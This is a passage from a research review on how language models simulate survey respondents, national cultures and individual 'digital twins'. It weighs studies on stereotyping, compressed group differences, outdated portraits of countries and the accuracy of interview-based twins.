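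This result is worrying for chatbots with memory, but it is preliminary. The test used only one model, which still had the profile, and many of the notes described values that are common in the person's group anyway. The paper also doesn't report whether the answers became more accurate. Notes about someone's real values could have brought the answers closer to both the person and the group.

### When groups come out too similar

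Other researchers have found that models flatten differences between groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models and GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, on four World Values Survey questions. The profiles gave country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, but not politics. In 43 of 52 tests, the typical difference between groups was smaller in the model's answers than in real life. This was true of every test on happiness and political ideology. The nine tests with exaggerated differences all concerned religious attendance or trust in other people.

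Some of the real groups had only about 20 people, so chance made them look more different from each other than they are. This makes the models' differences look too small by comparison. But in 28 of the tests, the model gave one randomly drawn answer per respondent, so chance affected its groups in the same way. The model's differences were still too small in 22 of those 28 tests.

The models also tended to misjudge which groups differ from each other. Suppose three groups have average answers of 4, 5 and 6, and a model swaps the second and third. The typical difference between groups stays the same, but the model is wrong about which groups resemble each other. da Silva and colleagues checked for this by correlating the real and simulated differences across all pairs of groups. The median correlation was only 0.06 across 164 tests, some of them on models with extra cultural training. In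 157 of the tests, predicting the overall average for every group would have been at least as accurate as using the model.

These results conflict less with over-determination than they seem to. If a model shrinks the gap between two groups to 80% of its real size but halves the spread within them, the ratio of gap to spread is 1.6 times its real value, so group membership still explains too much of the variation. The studies also used different profiles. Bang and colleagues stated each person's party and ideology, and people write much more about how Democrats and Republicans disagree than about how happy divorced Australians with a mid-level education are. Some of the groups in *Population Fidelity* also came from different countries, and compression between societies is a separate subject.

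### A model that barely reacts

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, reports a result that appears to directly contradict all the findings about exaggeration. Robbani gave Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, short descriptions of survey respondents that combined two traits, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18–29 and a Democrat. Robbani followed each description with a question from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer's letter.

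Replacing the whole identity with another hardly changed the answers. On average, it brought the prediction closer to the second group's real answers by 0.004, less than 2% of the total error of about 0.37. A post-trained version of Mistral did little better, at 3.9%. If these figures are typical, identity barely affects models' predictions and is far from determining them.

This measure understates the effect of changing the identity, though. It compares the change in the prediction with Mistral's total error, which was large for every group. It also counts only movement toward the second group's real answers, so changes in the wrong direction cancel out changes in the right one. Comparing the change with the real difference between groups is more informative. In Robbani's one example, 18–29-year-olds and 50–64-year-olds differed by 11 points, and changing the identity moved the prediction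 by 1.7 points, or about 15% of the real gap. Even by this comparison, the model severely flattened the difference.

Mistral's weak reaction doesn't mean it lacked information about the groups. Robbani compared how much each pair of groups differed in the surveys with how much the model's internal activity differed when it read their descriptions. In one small component of the model, these differences matched fairly well for age and party, and for education and income (correlations of about 0.67), but poorly for race and religion. A linear probe on the same component predicted the groups' answers 21–31% more accurately than the model's own output did.

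Robbani then copied internal activity from a run about one group into a run about another, to test whether the model used this information when it answered. The effects were small, and only the one for race combined with political ideology passed the strictest statistical test. The model's internal representation of those group differences was one of its less accurate ones. So a model can represent group differences reasonably well but make little use of that information in its answers. However, Robbani changed only one layer at a time in most of these tests, and the model may store the same information in several layers.

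Several differences between the studies help explain the conflict, including their prompts. Robbani's prompt described a respondent and left the model to complete the answer, without telling it to rely on the description. Zhong and colleagues instructed the model to "tailor your answer to reflect the user's situation", and Chen and colleagues told it to base its prediction only on the profile. A model that follows such instructions has to use the demographics, even when they have almost no bearing on the question.

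The results also depend on which traits are used. Changing race and political ideology together moved Mistral's answers by 9.2% of its error, compared with 1.0–3.6% for the other five combinations. The most extreme cases of over-determination in *When Synthetic Users Fail* also involved political views. But three of the combinations with little effect included the person's party, so a political label alone isn't enough to produce a large effect.

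Reading answers from letter probabilities is a less convincing explanation. Robbani acknowledges that this method can give different results from letting a model write freely, but Bang and colleagues used it with their open models and found exaggerated gaps in every survey.

Differences between the models probably account for a good part of the conflict. Mistral 7B is much smaller and older than the models Bang and colleagues tested. The model closest to it in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Llama 3.1 8B, also made groups too similar, with only about half the real distance between them. None of these studies tested the same model both ways, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

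## How well do models portray national cultures?

A model's answers fit some societies better than others, even when the prompt doesn't mention a country. When a prompt does name a country, researchers can compare the model's portrayal with surveys of the people who live there.

### When nobody names a country

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The latest version covers five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They told each model to answer ten values questions as "an average human being" and placed the answers on the two-score map of values described earlier, along with 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers leaned toward self-expression, which includes tolerance and concern for the environment, and most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.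 GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10).

Naming a country in the prompt brought the more recent models closer to the real positions of 71–81% of countries. It cut GPT-4o's distance from Jordan to 0.36, but raised its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43 and from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48.

It is harder to identify which culture newer models default to when no society is named. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how appropriate various everyday behaviours are, without naming a society, and compared the answers with each model's own portraits of 90 societies. The United States was the closest match for three models and came second to Australia for Claude. But when the answers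 were compared with real people's survey responses, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th, which suggests that the default is closer to the models' portrait of Americans than to what Americans actually said.

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four newer models how "a population of adults" would answer the values questions, and got a different result. The answers were closest to the models' own portraits of Uruguay, Argentina or Taiwan. The United States was among the five closest for three of the four models, but never first. These default answers weren't neutral either. They were 0.49–0.62 from the average country on the scale used in this study, compared with 0.40 for a point at the centre of the map. The two results may differ because Tao and colleagues asked for one person's answer, while Daryani and colleagues asked for the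 percentage of people choosing each answer.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The main experiment by Eriksson and colleagues tested how models portray named societies. It used a survey in which 25,422 people rated 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, with one of 10 situations, such as a party. Ratings ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating in each society, and repeated every request five times.

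They checked separately whether the models got the size and the pattern of the differences right. A model can get the pattern right while halving every difference, or get the size right while ranking the societies backwards.

The researchers compared the size of the differences between societies by dividing the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by that of the real averages. They compared the pattern of those differences by correlating the estimates with the real averages across societies. The table gives both measures averaged over the 150 scenarios, along with the average correlation across scenarios within a single society.

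| Model | Size of differences between societies (1 = real size) | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models were good at estimating which behaviours people in a society accept, but bad at estimating which societies accept a given behaviour more than others do. They understated the differences between societies. Avoiding extreme numbers doesn't explain this, because within a society their ratings of different scenarios were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as the real ones.

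Sampling error explains little of this, since correcting for it raised the ratios only to 0.47–0.54 and the correlations only to 0.26–0.40. After finding the compression in GPT-5, the researchers took the unusual safeguard of publicly registering a prediction that the other three models would show it too, then tested them.

The survey is a weaker part of the evidence because its samples weren't nationally representative. On average, 70% of respondents in a society were students. But the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone, and asking GPT-5 about university students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. Where the same respondents answered questions about values, their national averages correlated at 0.73–0.85 with those from representative surveys. The samples therefore seem good enough for correlations of around 0.3 to count as poor.

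The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies. These societies also tended to have more typical norms and clearer differences between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and most or all of the advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for these two properties. The smaller errors therefore may not mean that the models have learned more about rich countries.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also reports compression, with models placing all the countries it tested close together, near the middle of almost every one of Hofstede's six scales. Daryani and colleagues, however, found little compression on the map of values. Of eight combinations of a model and a map score, only three had a spread clearly below the real one, and the lowest was 0.65 times the real spread. One possible reason is that researchers have published versions of this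 map for decades, so a model may have learned roughly where each country belongs, whereas there is no comparable tradition of recording how people in different countries feel about everyday behavior such as singing on a bus.

### Why kissing is easier than talking

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The four models did well and badly on largely the same behaviours.

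A clue to the reason comes from a survey question about what someone who disapproved of a scenario would see as the main problem. Models did better on scenarios that more people called vulgar, as opposed to inconsiderate or senseless. The correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was still about 0.5 for every model after the researchers accounted for how much the real ratings varied between societies, so greater disagreement between societies about vulgar behaviour doesn't fully explain it. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance too.

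Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity than about other differences, which would be another case of reporting bias. A travel guide may well warn readers about kissing in public, but it is unlikely to mention that people in one country are slightly more relaxed about reading at a meal. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't examine the training data. The study also covered only 15 behaviours, so kissing, flirting and swearing could differ from the rest in some other way.

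### What prompting in another language changes

One objection is that the researchers asked about the world's cultures in English. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language but could answer the same question differently in another. A model may have better information about Turkish norms that it uses only when prompted in Turkish.

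Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. All four models improved, but not by much. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04–0.12, and the models recovered 22–69% of the missing variation between societies.

More variation does not necessarily mean more accuracy, though. With local languages, Claude's differences between societies grew from 0.41 to 0.82 of their real size, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Much of the added variation therefore did not match real differences between societies. A change of language might, for instance, change how a model uses the rating scale without adding any information about the country.

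To separate these effects, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Using a country's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the real ones in two of the four models, but both improvements were within the margin of error. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a simpler test, because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the differences between them in either English or Arabic. A prompt in Arabic may point a model to the Arab world in general, but it contains no information about how Algerians differ from Saudis.

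### Advice on personal dilemmas

More people ask chatbots for advice than for estimates of survey averages. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager. The prompts were in English or the language of one of ten countries, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

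Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country's values, based on the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey score. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at +1.85. Dilemmas about marriage and women's careers produced the largest gaps, while advice about challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey score. Japan was the only country with a gap in the other direction, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models follow a traditional image of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, which current Japanese survey answers contradict.

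These gaps are much less solid than they look because of problems with the survey scores. The paper says it compared the two marriage dilemmas with a question about divorce (Q45) and three others with a question about authority (Q71). But the data catalogue entry for the United States lists Q45 as a question about greater respect for authority (World Values Survey, 2024), and the entry for Cyprus lists Q71 as one about confidence in the government (World Values Survey, 2023). Whether someone trusts the government has little to do with whether they think they should question their doctor. Half of the dilemmas depend on these two questions.

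The scaling is also suspicious. Japan's score on the question about religion is exactly 5.00. The paper describes this as the end of the survey's own scale, but that would require every Japanese respondent to have given the same extreme answer. The scale more likely runs from the lowest to the highest score among the ten countries. Japan has the maximum score on four of the ten dilemmas, so any advice there short of the individualist extreme counts as too collectivist. Nigeria has the minimum score on both marriage dilemmas, so almost any advice on them counts as too individualist.

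The scores for the advice itself don't have this problem. When the prompts were in English and stated the country, advice averaged 4.40 for Germans, 3.50 for Japanese, Chinese and Mexican users, and 3.05 for Indians, so the models treated Japanese users as much more group-minded than Germans. If Japanese people are in fact among the more individualist of the ten populations, this reverses the real pattern. But the two scoring models were also given each user's country, so they may have introduced some of the stereotyping.

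Stating the country seemed to matter more than the language. With the country stated, switching to the local language made Claude's advice about 0.14 points more collectivist on a five-point scale and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist, but made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's. These shifts are small, and they rest on machine translations.

Even a correct survey score would be a questionable standard for advice, because someone who asks whether to leave an unhappy marriage isn't asking what most of their compatriots think. In one of the dilemmas, a doctor has recommended therapy to a person with severe anxiety, but the person's family objects. Advising the person to see the therapist counts as individualist on this scale, but it is probably good advice in both Lagos and Berlin.

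### Portraits that lag behind

If models portray Japan as it used to be, they may portray other countries that way too. Daryani and colleagues tested this with 40 countries that had taken part in the World Values Survey at least three times since about 1999. They asked Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate the percentage of people in each country who would choose each survey answer. Some prompts named a year and others did not.

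When no year was specified, the models placed countries fairly accurately. Their average distance from the latest survey ranged from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen, well below the average country's distance of 0.40 from the centre of the map. Japan was one of the exceptions, with only South Korea and Thailand placed further from their real positions. This fits the idea that models have a distorted image of Japan, though the researchers don't report whether that image is too traditional.

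For each country, the researchers looked for the survey round that best matched the model's portrait. For Gemini, the best match was on average 4.5 years older than the latest round, and for Claude it was 7 years older. But this method exaggerates the lag. Random errors can only make a portrait look out of date, because there are no future surveys for it to match. Averaged over all the countries, the models' portraits matched the latest survey best, though that survey was several years old by 2026.

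The models were worse at describing change. Ten countries had moved steadily in one direction, and the models typically reproduced only 45–68% of the movement. Six countries, including India and Japan, had reversed course. The models showed a sharp turn at the right time and at least half the real movement in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt barely improved the portraits.

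Eriksson and colleagues got similar results for everyday norms. They asked the models about the present and about twenty years earlier, then compared the difference between the answers with two real surveys. Gemini was right 65% of the time about whether a scenario had become more or less acceptable. The other three models were right 46–52% of the time, below the 56% they would have scored by always guessing "more acceptable".

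A model's training text spans decades and presumably contains far more about the Japan of the 1980s and 1990s than about last year's survey. The experiments don't test this explanation, and they can't rule out that the models have the right information but don't use it when a prompt names a year.

### Too alike on average, yet decisive for one person

Models can understate the differences between national averages and still treat nationality as if it determined what a person thinks, regardless of everything else about them. They can make both errors with groups within a country too.

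Suppose two countries average 4 and 6 on some question, with a standard deviation of 2 within each country. By the formula for two equal groups given earlier, nationality explains 2² / (2² + 4 × 2²), or 20%, of the variation. Now suppose a model gives the countries averages of 4.7 and 5.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 within each. The gap has shrunk from 2 points to 0.6, but nationality now explains 0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.2²), or 69%, of the variation. The countries look too alike if you compare their averages, but nearly all the simulated citizens of each country agree with each other and disagree with those of the other country.

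Wang's simulation of European survey respondents is a less obvious case. Giving the model only a respondent's country name produced the correlation of 0.52 with real national averages. Giving it the wrong country name made the results worse than giving it none. So the model clearly responded to nationality, though the spread of its national averages was only about a quarter of the real one.

The model kept about 0.6 times the real spread of answers among people from the same country. It shrank differences between countries more, which made nationality seem to matter too little. But when Wang reran the simulation, 95% of the variation within countries was random and unrelated to the person described. The remaining 5% corresponds to a spread of only about 0.13 times the real one. Averaging many runs would remove the randomness, and nationality would then count for about twice as much, relative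 to the rest of the description, as it does among real people. This estimate is rough because real people's answers are partly random too.

The model didn't portray countries especially well either. Wang compared it with a method that used no AI and predicted that each country would answer like the average of its neighbours. That method ranked countries slightly better, and its error in predicting their average answers was less than a third of the model's.

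Nationality can also affect how models portray individuals, in ways that opinion surveys don't capture. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) asked four small models to answer as someone from one of 110 countries and name the main emotion they would feel in thousands of real-life situations. The models attributed shame more often to people from Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often to Africans. When the situation was a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 answered as a Chinese person that it felt shame because the quarrel went against Confucian values, and as an American that it felt anxious about the relationship.

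The models' responses differed considerably from those of people from 16 countries who had reported such situations, especially for negative emotions. This is partly due to the prompt, which gave the model only a nationality and told it to stay in "strict accordance" with that identity, an instruction that encourages stereotypes. These models are also old and small, so newer ones may do better.

### Which findings survive a change of format

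Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that a model's apparent cultural values often depend on trivial features of the test. They asked five leading models from 2024 the same survey questions, but reordered the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey.

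An earlier study, which made GPT-4o choose between two groups of people, found that the model values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they forced a choice, but GPT-4o picked the neutral option every time they offered one.

They also found that telling models to answer as people from a given country worked badly. Depending on the prompt, the models' answers were about two or six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. But this comparison may be unfair if the human answers were national averages. Those averages would be close together, while a model that must pick one option per question would be far from them, as would most individual people. Eriksson and colleagues, and Daryani and colleagues, avoided this problem by asking models for averages or percentages.

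The finding that models understate differences in everyday norms between societies holds up best against the objection. Eriksson and colleagues also tried asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is, and using a 0–100 scale instead of the original one. In all 12 combinations of model and prompt, the differences between societies were 39–55% of their real size, and the correlations stayed between 0.21 and 0.33. The exact amount of compression is less certain, since the models reproduced 53–68% of the real variation on a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios. The link between vulgarity and accuracy kept its direction under every prompt, but in most cases the smaller test couldn't rule out that there was no link.

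The finding that the older OpenAI models have a Western default is also fairly reliable, since Tao and colleagues averaged ten wordings for all but the oldest model. But the wordings differed only in how they described the respondent, and the nearest country changed from one model to the next, so the result for Finland deserves little weight.

Daryani and colleagues repeated each question ten times but didn't vary the wording. They cite another study in which rewording the prompt barely changed the percentages that models gave, so the finding that the map is broadly accurate is probably reliable. The finer results about timing are less certain, because only Gemini's results on when countries changed passed all of the researchers' own checks.

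Wang's results partly confirm the objection. The model ranked countries backwards on 11 of 42 questions, including one on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of these, the scale ran in the opposite direction to the question, so a low number could mean strong agreement. In a follow-up with 22 questions, labelling the two ends of the scale in words removed most of the problem, which means the backwards rankings came mostly from the scale and not from errors about European attitudes. Naming the country still improved the rankings after this correction, so the model's reliance on nationality wasn't an artifact of the format.

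The audit of personal advice is the most vulnerable to effects of wording, because Jeripity Venkata used only one wording for each dilemma and one set of instructions for scoring the answers. Khan and colleagues found that even asking a model to explain itself before rating a job application could change which cultural values it appeared to prefer. Until someone repeats the audit with reworded dilemmas, correct survey questions and human judges from each country, the reversal for Japan remains a reasonable hypothesis.

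## Does detailed information about a person replace the stereotype?

A model that has only someone's age, sex and politics must guess everything else about them from those facts. Many researchers hope that a model with hundreds of facts about one person would stop relying on group stereotypes. They use the term *digital twin* for a language model that answers as one real person, based on extensive data about them.

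### Two-hour interviews

Much of the hope that detailed information can replace the stereotype comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In that study, an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, on subjects ranging from their life story to race and policing. One interviewee was a Republican who agreed with his party on immigration but supported abortion rights and legal marijuana, a combination that a party label would hide.

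The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and asked it to predict that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey. The model chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. When the participants themselves took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81.25% of their answers. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a relative accuracy of 0.85.

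A model given only demographic facts and political ideology reached a relative accuracy of 0.71, so the interview closed about half of the remaining gap to the person's own consistency. That is a large improvement, but people often quote the result as "85% accurate", which makes it sound as if the twin captured 85% of the person. Even random answers would have been right 27% of the time, for a relative accuracy of about 0.33.

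### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used a public dataset of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on topics such as their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news story and attitudes to hiring algorithms. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it complete the same studies.

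The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each outcome.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
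|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were about as accurate with 500 answers as with 14 demographic facts, and the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. Even the model with no information about anyone was nearly as accurate. The correlation improved more, but at 0.197 it still accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

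### Better ranking, same accuracy

Personal information can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people who have similar demographics and rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given full information might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

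The real results for this question were similar. Full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Such a twin could help a charity decide whom to call first, but it wouldn't be much better at predicting what each person would say.

As with the personality scores discussed earlier, a low error doesn't show that a digital twin reflects the particular person it represents. Many of the personality twins in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) stayed close to the population average or the model's default.

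Correlations can mislead too, depending on how they are calculated. Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.78 for the Big Five, far above anything in the mega-study, but they calculated it across the five traits within each person. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin can score well on this measure just by having a typical profile. In a later version of the study, interview-based twins scored 0.83 on this measure and demographic twins scored 0.73. When the researchers instead calculated the correlation across people for each trait, the interview-based twins scored only 0.56.

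### Close to the group, or far from the person?

Peng and colleagues tested for stereotyping by measuring how far apart sets of answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the full twins' answers were 0.132 from the demographic twins' answers, 0.175 from those of the model with no personal information, and 0.252 from the real people's answers. The researchers conclude that the full twins relied heavily on demographics and made little use of the other information about each person. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering like an average woman instead of a particular one.

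But these distances are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they seem, because people are hard to predict. Suppose the average answer in Maria's demographic group is 4, everything known about Maria makes 4.5 the best guess, and she answers 6. A twin that made perfect use of its information would answer 4.5. That is 0.5 from the demographic twin's answer and 1.5 from Maria's, so the twin would fail the test even though it hadn't stereotyped her.

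The mega-study suggests that the digital twins did poorly partly because the 500 earlier answers often contained little information about the new questions. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical program to predict answers to each new question from the same 500 answers, using data from up to 650 participants. Its predictions for other people had a correlation below 0.29 with their real answers, so it explained less than 9% of the differences between them. Even a twin as good as that program would have been much closer to the demographic guess than to the person.

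One of the 19 studies gives better evidence of stereotyping. In it, the twins of liberals supported regulating fees and surcharges more strongly than the liberals themselves did. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) also cites Florès's analysis of twins from the same dataset, which found that a few profile facts predicted the twins' answers better than real people's. This is the over-determination described earlier, though some of it could arise just because models answer more consistently than people. When Park and colleagues ran their newer interview-based twins twice, 96% of the twins' survey answers stayed the same, compared with 80% of the people's.

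### Whom the twins portray worse

Stereotyping is one of five distortions that Peng and colleagues identify. Another is that the twins differ too little from each other. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The third is unequal accuracy. The twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views, and more accurate for people who attended religious services moderately often. The researchers suggest that the less accurately predicted groups may be less well represented in the training data, but some people's answers may also be harder for anyone to predict. In the later version of the interview study, twins were least accurate for people who hadn't finished high school and people with household incomes under $10,000, who also changed their own answers most over two weeks. Among political groups, however, the interview-based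 twins were least accurate for moderates, so the finding about strong views may not generalise.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins' answers showed a stronger belief that people are fair and can be trusted, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms, than their human counterparts' answers did.

The researchers call the last of these hyper-rationality. For example, the twins knew far more about fees and surcharges than the people did. But they didn't always behave more rationally. People often stick with whichever option is preselected, as a well-known experiment on organ donation showed. The twins showed this effect strongly for organ donation but not in a newer test about green energy, while the real participants showed it only for green energy. The twins seem to have reproduced a famous result instead of the behaviour of the people they represented.

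### Newer models and richer data

In the mega-study, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not significantly improve the results. The best results came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0, which raised the correlation to 0.232 and accuracy to 0.752.

Park and colleagues got more encouraging results when they revised their study in November 2026. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. They also built some twins from people's other survey answers alone, and some from those answers combined with the interview. To test for stereotyping, they checked whether each twin agreed more often with the person or with a simulation given only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party.

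| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person | Agreement with the demographic simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with a short self-description | 60% | 75% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69% | 72% |
| Twin with interview | 69% | 72% |
| Twin with both | 73% | 69% |
| The person, two weeks later | 80% | 60% |

Only the twins given both the interview and the survey answers agreed more often with the person than with the stereotype. The difference was 3.6 points, and it grew to 7.6 points on questions that the person had answered the same way both times. On those questions, twins given only the interview or only the survey answers also agreed slightly more often with the person. This supports the idea that inconsistent human answers make twins look more stereotyped than they are.

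Still, some stereotyping remained. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 in real people, 0.57 in the demographic simulation, and 0.38 in the twins with both kinds of information, so even the best twins' attitudes followed ideology too closely. Personal information also didn't improve accuracy on games that involved sharing or risking real money.

The improvement came mainly from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o on the survey whether it had only demographics or all the data, so it wasn't noticeably better at using personal details. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

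The two research teams probably reached different conclusions mostly because they asked different kinds of questions. In the interview study, the transcript stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a reader could infer the answer to about four in ten. Some twins also had the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. Five hundred answers about personality and reasoning give much less information about whether someone would value a luxury product more if it had a digital certificate.

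Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) provide further evidence for this explanation in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The best accuracy was 0.788 and the best correlation was 0.590, about three times the correlation in the mega-study, even though the twins ran on open models. Someone's answers about work, family and household presumably reveal a lot about their other answers on those subjects. A company that tests its twins on questions like the ones it built them from could therefore find them much less accurate than expected when it asks about a new product.

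### Interviews, questionnaires and messages

In the 2026 version of the interview study, twins built from interviews and twins built from questionnaires tied in accuracy when the researchers withheld only the answers to the questions being asked. Interviews helped more with work, religion and well-being, while survey answers helped more with attitudes. In the original version, interview twins had a relative accuracy of 0.85 on the General Social Survey, compared with 0.76 for questionnaire twins, but the researchers had tested only 100 people and withheld every answer in the same category as the question.

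The wording of the interviews mattered little. Replacing the transcripts with bullet points lowered accuracy by less than one point, and deleting 80% of each transcript lowered it by only about two points.

It is less clear whether a summary of a person's questionnaire answers works as well as the full answers. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) cites a test in which a summary did worse, whereas Peng and colleagues found little difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann got more accurate digital twins from raw answers than from a narrative summary with all three of their models. Adding more answers also helped, but with diminishing returns.

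More detail about individuals doesn't necessarily improve comparisons between groups. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examined differences between political parties and found that adding a written description of each person helped some models and hurt others.

Message histories are different because they show how someone writes to friends. This matters when a twin is meant to pass as the person rather than predict their survey answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% figure doesn't measure whether people who know someone could distinguish them from their twin.

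Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested this with a system that could search ten years of one researcher's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with two anonymous participants about problems such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, then guessed which one was the researcher. They chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the choice was between the system and a friend imitating the researcher, they chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Random guessing could easily have produced either result, so the experiment doesn't show that the system can pass as the researcher or that it imitates him or her better than a friend does. It also tested imitations of only one person, and the rules discouraged the personal questions that might have exposed an impostor.

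A model may also imitate a person's style convincingly but get their opinions wrong. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another experiment, the Individual Turing Test. In it, training a model on someone's messages captured their everyday style better, but letting the model look up relevant messages worked better for opinions and preferences. The imitations fooled strangers much more often than people who knew the person being imitated.

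### Training on individuals

Training a model on many people's answers might teach it to use personal information better. Peng and colleagues tried this by hiding the answers in their 500-question dataset and training GPT-4.1 to fill them in. The trained model did no better on the 19 new studies. They also tested Centaur, which other researchers had trained on ten million choices from psychology experiments. It was more accurate than the Llama model it was built from, but less accurate than ordinary GPT-4.1.

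Park and colleagues had more success with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. They trained it on some participants' interviews and answers and tested it on other participants. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, above the 72.8% that Claude Opus 5.5 reached without such training. However, the model had learned from other people's answers to the test questions, and a new survey would have no such answers to learn from. A conventional statistical program that also had those answers reached 72.6% without using the interviews.

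Training was also a poor substitute for information about the person. The same model reached just 62.2% when trained with only demographics as input. Even the version trained with full information had trouble with the money games, where it made smaller errors than the untrained twins only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

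## What do stereotyped portraits look like in writing and pictures?

A self-description or picture can stereotype someone through what it includes and leaves out. This is harder to spot than a difference between survey answers, which are numbers and easy to compare. For example, a portrait of a Mexican-American accountant could stereotype her without making any false statements if it were entirely about her grandmother's cooking.

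### Telling a caricature from an ordinary comment

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed an early way to measure caricature in free text. They look for texts that reveal a lot about the supposed writer's category and little about the subject. For example, before a model writes online comments about computers as a nonbinary person, the researchers have it write comments about computers as "a person" and comments on no particular topic as a nonbinary person.

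Next, they train a simple classifier to tell the nonbinary person's comments about computers from those of the unspecified person. If it does no better than chance, the persona made no detectable difference, so the comments don't count as caricature.

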